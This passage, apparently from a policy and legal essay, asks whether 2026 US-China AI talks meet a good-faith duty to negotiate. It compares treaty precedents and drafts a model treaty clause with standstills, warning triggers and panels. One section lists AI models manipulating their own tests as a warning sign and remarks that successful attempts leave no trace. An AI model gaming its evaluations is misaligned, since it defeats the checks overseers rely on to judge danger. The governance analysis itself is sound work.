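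Yang reports that the incident channel was at first little more than an open line between Bessent and He, with no standing group of technical experts. In mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Bessent described his plans for the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of them, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Neither country committed to slowing AI development.

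Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced tighter limits on Chinese access to AI chips. Trump told NBC that both leaders favored at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He said the same day that he opposed strong regulation.

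The next day Bessent announced what seems to be the most specific result. He said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, and that AI should not be autonomous in such operations. The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It doesn't mention a military commitment or the round of the AI dialogue due that month. Until China confirms Bessent's version, it's safer to treat it as an American description of a conversation. The presidents plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

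### Would these talks satisfy the clause?

Today neither country could successfully complain that the other had failed to negotiate limits on AI, because neither has promised to negotiate them. An agreement to "exchange views" is close to Chile's willingness to listen to Bolivia, which created no duty to negotiate. The clause would create that duty, and a tribunal would then look at what the two governments had discussed and how.

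| What they agreed | Restraint or information? |
|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons (2024) | Restraint, but on one use of AI and not on building more capable systems |
| AI dialogue (2026) | Information |
| Channel for AI incidents (2026) | Information |
| Comparing methods of testing models (expected, 2026) | Information, though a later limit could build on it |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication (planned, 2026) | Information, and not specific to AI |
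| Human involvement in major military operations (2026, on Bessent's account) | Restraint on use, if China confirms it |
| "Minimum guardrails" (2026) | Impossible to say until somebody defines them |

The two commitments on human control are the only ones that clearly limit what either country may do. They would count as steps toward ending the "arms race" on the narrow reading of that term, since they concern weapons, but they would do very little to end it on the wider reading, because a country could keep a person in charge of every missile and still train the largest systems it could afford.

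Lonergan reaches a similar judgment without referring to Article VI. She points out that the dialogue and the channel would not restrain AI development in either country and have no means of verification or enforcement. In her view they are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other and avoid accidental escalation, rather than arms control. This seems right. Such steps are worth having because they may prevent a war that starts with a misunderstanding, but they don't do what the clause requires.

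The clause would require the United States and China to negotiate further restraint on AI. Regular meetings to exchange technical advice would not fulfill that duty, even if the two countries were on good terms and might learn something from them.

The best defense of the 2026 talks is that governments have to prepare before they can agree on limits. The two governments can't agree to withhold models until they pass a test if neither knows how the other tests its models. Exchanging methods could therefore count as an early part of a negotiation about limits. Roscini's question about lesser steps under Article VI would be useful here: does the step begin an honest process or serve to delay one? The public record from 2026 doesn't settle this, and neither government has said that the exchange of testing methods is meant to lead to a limit.

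Persistence would be the easiest part of the standard for both countries to meet. Their leaders met three times in seven months and planned a fourth meeting, which is far more attention than most arms control talks receive. Neither side walked out or ignored an agreed procedure. If a round of the dialogue slipped from November to December or January, that would not be an abnormal delay, even at the speed of AI progress METR reports.

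It would be harder to show that both sides were open to changing their positions. Trump's statement in September that he wanted to leave AI where it was would be the strongest evidence against the United States, because it comes close to rejecting every limit in principle. His support for minimum guardrails two months later would help the US case, much as Greece benefited from softening its position on its neighbor's name. Xi consistently spoke more favorably of limits, but "human control" commits China to very little, and in these statements he didn't offer to restrict any Chinese system.

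Judges would give more weight to what the negotiators did in private than to speeches, but the talks between Bessent and He have no mediator who could describe them. The test for proving bad faith is strict, so judges would be unlikely to find against either country after only a few months of talks. A complaint would be much stronger if the two governments had only exchanged views for two years, because the accuser could point to a series of meetings at which nobody had proposed a limit.

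The American chip controls of November would probably not change this assessment, because the two countries had not agreed to a standstill and the controls didn't stop their leaders from meeting three days later.

### What a government could do about its own companies

Private companies build most of the systems the two governments would be negotiating about, so each government would need a way to make its companies comply with any agreement. The United States has shown it can act quickly on chips. The Commerce Department's November rules cover both sales to China and remote access to chips in other countries. Strict limits on what American companies may train at home would probably need a new law.

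A government couldn't use the lack of such a law as a permanent excuse. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may not justify breaking a treaty by citing its domestic law. If the United States had a duty to negotiate, it therefore could not keep rejecting limits on the ground that it had no power over its companies while never asking Congress for that power. Congress could still refuse, and the president could then honestly give that refusal as the reason for rejecting the limits.

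The Next Web reported in November 2026, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, that two leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, had proposed that AI labs agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, and the limits would change over time.

The suggested measure is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and its perplexity is low if it gave high probabilities to the words that came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Since lower perplexity means better prediction, the limit would presumably be a floor that a lab could not go below without showing its safeguards.

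As a possible "effective measure", a perplexity floor has one clear advantage over a training compute cap. It would not get looser as training methods improved, because perplexity measures a result of training.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful work. This training can make a model much better at writing software without making it better at predicting text, so a company that had reached the floor could keep making its systems more capable.

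These are serious objections, and an agreement between two countries would add others. Each country's inspectors would need to test the other's unreleased models. They would have to keep the test passages secret, because a model that had seen them in training would score too well. A company might also make a dangerous model look worse at prediction than it was. Perplexity depends on the language of the text and on how a model splits it into pieces, so the two countries would need a common unit to compare results.

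The proposal could still be useful in a negotiation. A government under a duty to negotiate doesn't have to wait for a perfect measure, and perplexity could be one of several tests alongside a compute cap. If China proposed such a limit, the United States could reject it for Kaplan's reasons. But it would have difficulty claiming that there was nothing to discuss, because two of its leading companies had treated the idea as worth discussing. It should probably suggest a better measure.

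The exchange between the companies would not fulfill the American duty. OpenAI and Anthropic are not parties to any treaty, and either can change its mind. An agreement between them would also leave out their Chinese rivals, and competitors who agree to hold back their products may face antitrust claims. A government could solve both problems by proposing the limit to the other country and writing the agreed limit into law for every company at home.

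## What wording would make an AI promise more likely to be kept?

States would probably be more likely to keep a promise to negotiate on AI if it set dates and imposed consequences for stalling. The evidence, from a handful of older treaties, is only suggestive. Almost any change that strengthened the clause would also give the United States or China a reason to refuse it, so the drafters would have to choose which ones to fight for.

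### Five other promises to negotiate later

Article VI is one of several treaty provisions that leave a hard subject for later. The table lists five others and the time from each promise to a signed agreement.

| Promise | Subject | Deadline | Result | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited test ban (1963), preamble | Ending all nuclear tests | None | Comprehensive ban signed in 1996, not in force | 33 |
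| Biological Weapons Convention (1972), Article IX | Banning chemical weapons | None ("early agreement") | Chemical Weapons Convention signed in 1993, in force in 1997 | About 21 |
| SALT I interim agreement (1972), Article VII | Further limits on long-range nuclear arms | None, but the interim limits lasted only five years | SALT II signed in 1979, never in force | 7 |
| Climate convention (1992), Article 4 | Reviewing whether rich countries' commitments were adequate | First conference of the parties | Kyoto Protocol signed off in 1997, in force in 2005 | About 5½ |
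| WTO Agreement on Agriculture (1994), Article 20 | Further cuts in farm support and trade barriers | A date for starting talks, none for finishing | A 2015 decision to end export subsidies, but no general deal | About 22, for a partial result |

Article IX of the Biological Weapons Convention is the closest parallel to Article VI. Governments could not agree on how to verify a chemical weapons ban, so they banned biological weapons first and promised to continue negotiating in good faith about chemical ones. According to UNODA's *Chemical Weapons*, negotiations took twelve years before the Conference on Disarmament adopted the chemical convention in September 1992, so the main talks began around 1980, eight years after the promise. Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran before the convention was adopted.

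The final stage went quickly because the chairman, Adolf von Wagner of Germany, wrote a text himself. According to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists, the United States accepted his draft on 23 July 1992. He offered changes on 7 August to satisfy the doubters, and the conference adopted the convention less than four weeks later.

A full test ban took longer. The parties to the 1963 treaty said in its preamble that they were "determined to continue negotiations" on ending all test explosions (FCDO, 1964), but they went on testing underground for decades. Talks in Geneva finally produced a text in August 1996, but the talks required consensus and India blocked it. Its supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote on 10 September (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026). President Clinton signed it two weeks later (Council on Foreign Relations, *Bill Clinton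 Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*). The ban remains fragile. The United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026).

Fixed dates seem to have helped, though it matters what the date is for. WTO members promised only to start talks on agriculture by a set date. They started on time in 2000 and then missed one target after another. The climate convention required its first conference, held in Berlin in 1995, to review whether the existing commitments were adequate. The parties decided they were not, set a 1997 deadline for negotiating a protocol, and met it.

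Naming the goal clearly seems to matter less. Ending "all test explosions" is about as clear as a goal can be, and it still took 33 years to produce a treaty banning them.

A quick signature is also a poor measure of success. SALT II never took effect, and the United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. The Chemical Weapons Convention was slow to negotiate but has done best of the three, since its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by 2023.

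Five hand-picked cases can't show that the wording caused these outcomes. The bans on chemical weapons and nuclear tests both came soon after the Cold War ended, which probably mattered more than anything in the earlier treaties. States may also set deadlines mainly when they already expect to agree. The results also depend on which cases are included. The 1985 ozone convention contained no binding cuts but led to the Montreal Protocol about two and a half years later, so adding it would make this kind of promise look far more effective. Adding Article VI, which has led to no disarmament treaty after 58 years, would make it look less effective.

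### Naming the goal and setting dates

The clause modeled on Article VI in Miotti and Wasil's draft doesn't name a final goal, so a government could present almost any meeting about AI as a step toward ending the race. Naming a goal would prevent this. If the clause called for "a verified limit on training compute that applies to every party", talks in which governments only exchanged information would plainly not satisfy it.

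A leading AI state would fear a repeat of the 1996 advisory opinion. It might also doubt that compute will still be the right thing to limit in five years. The drafters could address both concerns fairly easily by specifying the kind of limit but not a number, and by adding that no state has to accept a particular text.

A deadline would address the oldest complaint about Article VI, that it lets the nuclear-weapon states negotiate forever. But a final deadline with no consequence is easy to miss. In 2000, the parties to the NPT promised to conclude a fissile material treaty within five years, and they did not. An earlier deadline for a complete draft would be more useful, because it would give everyone a text to react to and show well before the final deadline which government was delaying the talks.

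Deadlines also favor whichever side needs the agreement less. If the United States were pulling ahead, it could let the date pass and keep its lead while China pressed for an agreement. The United States might still refuse a deadline, because it would take most of the blame if the talks missed it.

### Freezing the race during the talks

The nuclear case illustrates why a weaker party wants a standstill. The strategic arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union were due to begin in autumn 1968 but started a year late. *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that during that year the United States successfully tested missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The United States was five years ahead of the Soviet Union on these missiles, and the talks did not restrict them.

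The SALT I agreement of 1972 was a kind of standstill. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*, the United States and the Soviet Union could not start building more fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, and they promised to keep negotiating. But they could modernize their existing missiles. Both put more warheads on each missile, so the number of warheads grew despite the freeze on launchers.

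An AI standstill could fail in the same way. Suppose the parties froze the size of the largest training run for a year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. If that is right, a run at the end of the freeze could achieve roughly what would have taken a run three times larger at the start. The parties would need to know when they signed that a freeze on compute would slow the race without stopping it.

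The bigger obstacle is that a freeze preserves whatever lead exists when it starts. In 1972, SALT I allowed the Soviet Union up to 950 submarine missile launchers and the United States only 710. Although the United States led in warheads, Congress disliked this and asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. China would have a similar complaint about a freeze that left American companies with larger systems.

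When asked whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes him to show why rivals need ways to check on each other before they agree to stop.

A short freeze that both sides can renew might be acceptable where a long one isn't. Yang reports that in September 2026 Trump and Xi extended their trade truce by only two months. This is limited evidence, because tariffs are much easier to observe than training runs, but it suggests that the two governments can accept short commitments while they talk about longer ones.

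### Making failure costly

Article VI sets no consequence if the talks fail. An AI treaty could include a clause that tightens its limits automatically unless the parties agree on something else. For example, a cap on training compute might fall to a third of its value each year. This would roughly hold capabilities level, on the estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls at the same rate.

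The Montreal Protocol has a milder version. Its parties can vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up cuts in chemicals the treaty already controls, and the decision binds everyone, including those who voted against it. They have preferred consensus, but a government that refuses to compromise knows the others could outvote it. In 1990 they used the procedure to turn a 50 percent cut in the main ozone-destroying chemicals into a complete phase-out.

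The United States tried something like this in 1972, though as a threat rather than a rule. It declared that if the two sides did not agree on more complete limits within five years, it could have grounds to leave the treaty restricting missile defenses. The two sides missed that deadline, but the United States stayed in the treaty. Governments often find that carrying out such a threat would hurt them too, which is the main argument for making the consequence automatic.

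Automatic tightening gives the party that would suffer less from a lower cap little reason to compromise, because it gets what it wants if the talks fail. If Chinese companies had learned from chip shortages to train good models with less computation, for example, China could stall while the falling cap hurt American companies more than its own. The United States would probably reject automatic tightening for that reason, and because the Senate rarely approves limits it has not seen. China has no obvious reason to trust the formula either.

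### A trigger both sides can measure

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two countries agree now on when to slow down, instead of negotiating over how fast AI should advance. They would slow or pause specified kinds of development once agreed warning signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, and before anyone reached it. The warning signs she suggests include rapid growth in the AI research that AI does on its own, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, and unusual jumps in computing use.

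This would help with a gap in Article VI, which doesn't specify when words must turn into restraint. It also requires less of governments today, since a state that doubts the danger can expect the trigger never to go off. *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a conditional treaty for similar reasons, under which a network of AI safety institutes, including China's, would decide which models are safe.

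Most of the difficulty is in measuring danger. Computing use is fairly easy to count but is a poor indicator of danger. A model's attempts to manipulate its tests are a better indicator, but a company can dispute them, and successful attempts leave no sign. Wagman points out that placing independent evaluators inside a company solves the problem for that company but does not let Beijing know what an American lab is doing. The leading AI state would also object that its own systems would probably trigger the warning first, giving its rival a say in when American companies stop.

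### Someone to judge

A treaty could give the International Court of Justice authority over disputes about the clause, which would remove the obstacle that kept six of the nine Marshall Islands cases from starting. It could add that a written complaint is enough to establish a dispute, and that both leading AI states must take part in any case about the talks between them.

Neither government is likely to agree. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's authority in 1985, after Nicaragua sued it, and China has never given one. Both would also have to reveal what their negotiators offered.

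The WTO's record is another reason to expect only limited help from a court. WTO members accept binding rulings on trade disputes, and panels have ruled against farm subsidies that broke existing rules. But no panel could make the members agree on new rules, and the agriculture talks stalled. A court is most useful for the parts of a clause with dates and numbers, such as a standstill.

Governments would be more likely to accept a panel that investigates and reports but doesn't give orders, or a chair with the power to write a draft. Neither could force a government to agree, but both would make secrecy less useful to a government that is stalling.

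### How should the limits end?

An expiry date would give other states the leverage that non-nuclear-weapon states lost when they made the NPT permanent. It can also leave no limits in place, as happened when New START expired in February 2026. The SALT I limits were due to lapse on 3 October 1977, but in late September the United States and the Soviet Union separately announced that they would keep observing them while they negotiated SALT II. Such informal restraint depends on the politicians in office. NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)* records that President Reagan abandoned the unratified SALT II limits in May 1986, citing Soviet violations.

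Finke studied how an agreement to limit AI should end. He assumed that the NATO countries and China had signed an agreement capping training compute, and that some states outside it could still build fairly advanced AI. He surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and ozone, and found that none sets out conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has done its job. Most of their exit rules cover withdrawal by a single state.

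He then graded possible conditions for raising the cap on four criteria:

- **Accuracy**, or how well the condition tracks the real danger, which he ranked first.
- **Sovereignty**, or how much freedom it leaves each state.
- **Verifiability**, or how easily everyone can tell that the parties have met it.
- **Precedent** in earlier treaties.

A fixed end date scored high on verifiability and precedent but low on accuracy, partly because companies could spend the final months preparing to race. Progress in safety research and in society's ability to cope with AI scored high on accuracy, but it is harder to verify and has little precedent. If the limits were to end after a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted them to continue could cause an accident.

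Finke recommends a five-year agreement. A new organization would spend that time working out conditions for raising the cap. These would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it.

A state could withdraw because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. He chose that period because builders have finished a leading-edge data center in about four months, and members would need to respond just as fast if an outsider started one. Roughly a quarter of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had notice periods that short. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

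The plan's weakness is that the cap would end if the parties could not agree even on an extension, so a state that wanted to race would only have to wait. Finke was also designing a way to loosen limits, whereas a good-faith negotiation clause is meant to produce tighter ones. And four months is a long time in AI development, because at METR's doubling rate, the length of tasks that models can complete would slightly more than double before a withdrawal took effect.

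An expiry date would work better on a single provision than on the whole treaty. Suppose a treaty let the leading AI states exceed a limit that bound everyone else. That exception could expire while the limit stayed. The leaders would then need the other parties' votes to keep the exception, and they would have to show some progress to get them. This would recreate the leverage of 1995 without risking the whole treaty. The United States and China would dislike it intensely, because countries with no AI industry would be voting on what American and Chinese companies may build.

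### Would the United States and China accept any of this?

The United States and China have both publicly rejected a slowdown. On 14 September 2026, Trump wrote that the only guardrail America needs is a strong and smart president, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the American debate "fear-mongering" (ChinaTechNews, *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026). Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published in China's state-run *Global Times*, quotes Chinese experts who see American calls for a slowdown as a way to contain China. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement was unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

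Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. The table uses made-up numbers to show what that claim depends on. It gives the value of each outcome to the United States, and China's values are the same with the roles reversed.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
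| **United States holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **United States races** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that China holds back. On average, holding back is worth 4*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better if *p* is above two-thirds, so the United States should hold back only if it is fairly confident that China will too.

Suppose inspectors would catch Chinese cheating early enough to raise the worst outcome from 0 to 1. Holding back is then worth 1 + 3*p, and the required confidence drops to one-half. Verification and a quick complaints procedure can help in this way. The same logic supports Wagman's aim of making cheating detectable and damaging to the cheater, and her view that a pact can work without trust. Martin and Kelly's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) claims that states can constrain advanced AI development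 in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

But if racing alone were worth 5, because the winner would dominate the century, racing would be better whatever China did, and no wording could fix that. The disagreement is therefore about whether winning the race is worth more than a shared halt. Martin and Kelly's conclusion holds if leaders think the winner might lose control of its own system, or provoke a war. Many officials in both countries don't seem to believe this yet.

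Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual deal. The first point seems right, so a standstill should set one ceiling for both countries, high enough for the one behind to catch up.

The threat is riskier because it would support the Chinese suspicion that safety talks are really about containment, though hard bargaining of this kind isn't bad faith in law. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would rely more on restraint and reassurance. A clause could combine the two approaches by barring new chip restrictions during the standstill, with the United States offering to give up a threat in exchange for a limit.

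Others would postpone restraint. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has a security interest in cooperating with China on AI safety without slowing its own development. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular exchanges between technical experts that are expressly not negotiations, with limits on releases to follow only after trust has grown. This is the easiest route for both governments, and the 2026 dialogue resembles it, but neither government has to move on to limits. A clause that sets a date for a first draft could let the experts begin with these exchanges and make it harder for them to go no further.

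### What have other governments asked for?

Governments without leading AI companies have mostly asked for access to AI and a voice in its governance. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which China proposed and more than 140 countries co-sponsored. The African Union's AI strategy, from the same month, focuses on infrastructure, data and skills.

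Governments have asked for restraint most clearly on weapons. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a General Assembly resolution that set up consultations on autonomous weapons, and more than 120 support a binding treaty on them. No comparable group of governments seems to have demanded limits on the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

So these governments may value a promise of further restraint less than Mexico did in 1967. If they could vote on whether the leading AI states kept a privilege, many might trade their votes for chips and models instead of insisting on tighter limits. For the vote to produce restraint, drafters would need to guarantee these governments a share of AI's benefits elsewhere in the treaty, so that they didn't have to trade their votes for it.

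### A model clause

The clause below is for a treaty that lets the leading AI states continue to exceed a limit that binds other states. Annex A would list the leading states, at first the United States and China, and Annex B would list the warning signs.

**Article N: Negotiation of further limits** (author's illustration, not taken from any treaty or proposal)

1. The Parties shall negotiate in good faith a verified limit on the training of AI systems, to apply equally to all Parties and to companies under their jurisdiction.
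2. The talks shall open within 30 days of this treaty's entry into force, and the chair shall circulate a full draft within six months.
3. For twelve months after the talks open, no leading AI state shall allow a training run larger than the largest that any of them declared at signature, or impose new restrictions on another's access to AI chips.
4. If the evaluators report a warning sign listed in Annex B, the leading AI states shall suspend the training concerned for 60 days and meet within seven.
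5. If the Parties have adopted no limit after twelve months, the chair shall open the latest draft for signature, and any leading AI state that does not sign shall publish its reasons.
6. Any right of a leading AI state to exceed a limit that binds other Parties shall end after three years unless two-thirds of the Parties renew it.
7. After giving written notice, any Party may ask a panel to report on whether a leading AI state has complied with this Article. All leading AI states shall take part.

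The United States and China would probably try to strike out paragraphs 3 and 6 first, because those would restrict them before they had agreed to anything new. The main choices of wording are these:

- **"shall negotiate"** replaces "undertakes to pursue negotiations", which Ford reads as allowing for talks that never take place. It still doesn't oblige anyone to reach an agreement.
- **"verified"** is the idea that American and Soviet negotiators left out of Article VI. Here it rules out a joint declaration that nobody can check.
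- **"apply equally to all Parties"** names an end state without a number. It also answers the fear of permanent second place, though a country with better training methods would keep that advantage.
- **"companies under their jurisdiction"** stops a government from describing the race as ordinary commerce.
- **"a full draft within six months"** gives the chair the role that von Wagner played in 1992. At the pace of AI progress METR reports, a longer period would be hard to justify.
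- **"the largest that any of them declared"** sets a common ceiling, which the state behind can reach and the state ahead can't exceed. A government could exaggerate its largest run to raise the ceiling, so inspectors would need to see the records.
- **"new restrictions on another's access to AI chips"** would leave existing American controls in place. China would want them lifted, and the United States would want to keep the right to add more.
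- **"for 60 days"** makes the suspension end by itself, so that one disputed test result can't become a permanent ban.
- **"open the latest draft for signature"** copies the way supporters of the test ban got around a veto in 1996. It binds only the states that sign, but a leader that stays out has to explain itself in public.
- **"unless two-thirds of the Parties renew it"** puts the burden on the states with the privilege. Everyone else's limit continues whatever the vote.
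- **"After giving written notice"** meets the test that the Marshall Islands failed in 2016.
- **"All leading AI states shall take part"** responds to Judge Tomka's objection that nobody can judge one side of a negotiation without hearing the other. The panel only reports, because neither country is likely to let outsiders order it to change its position.
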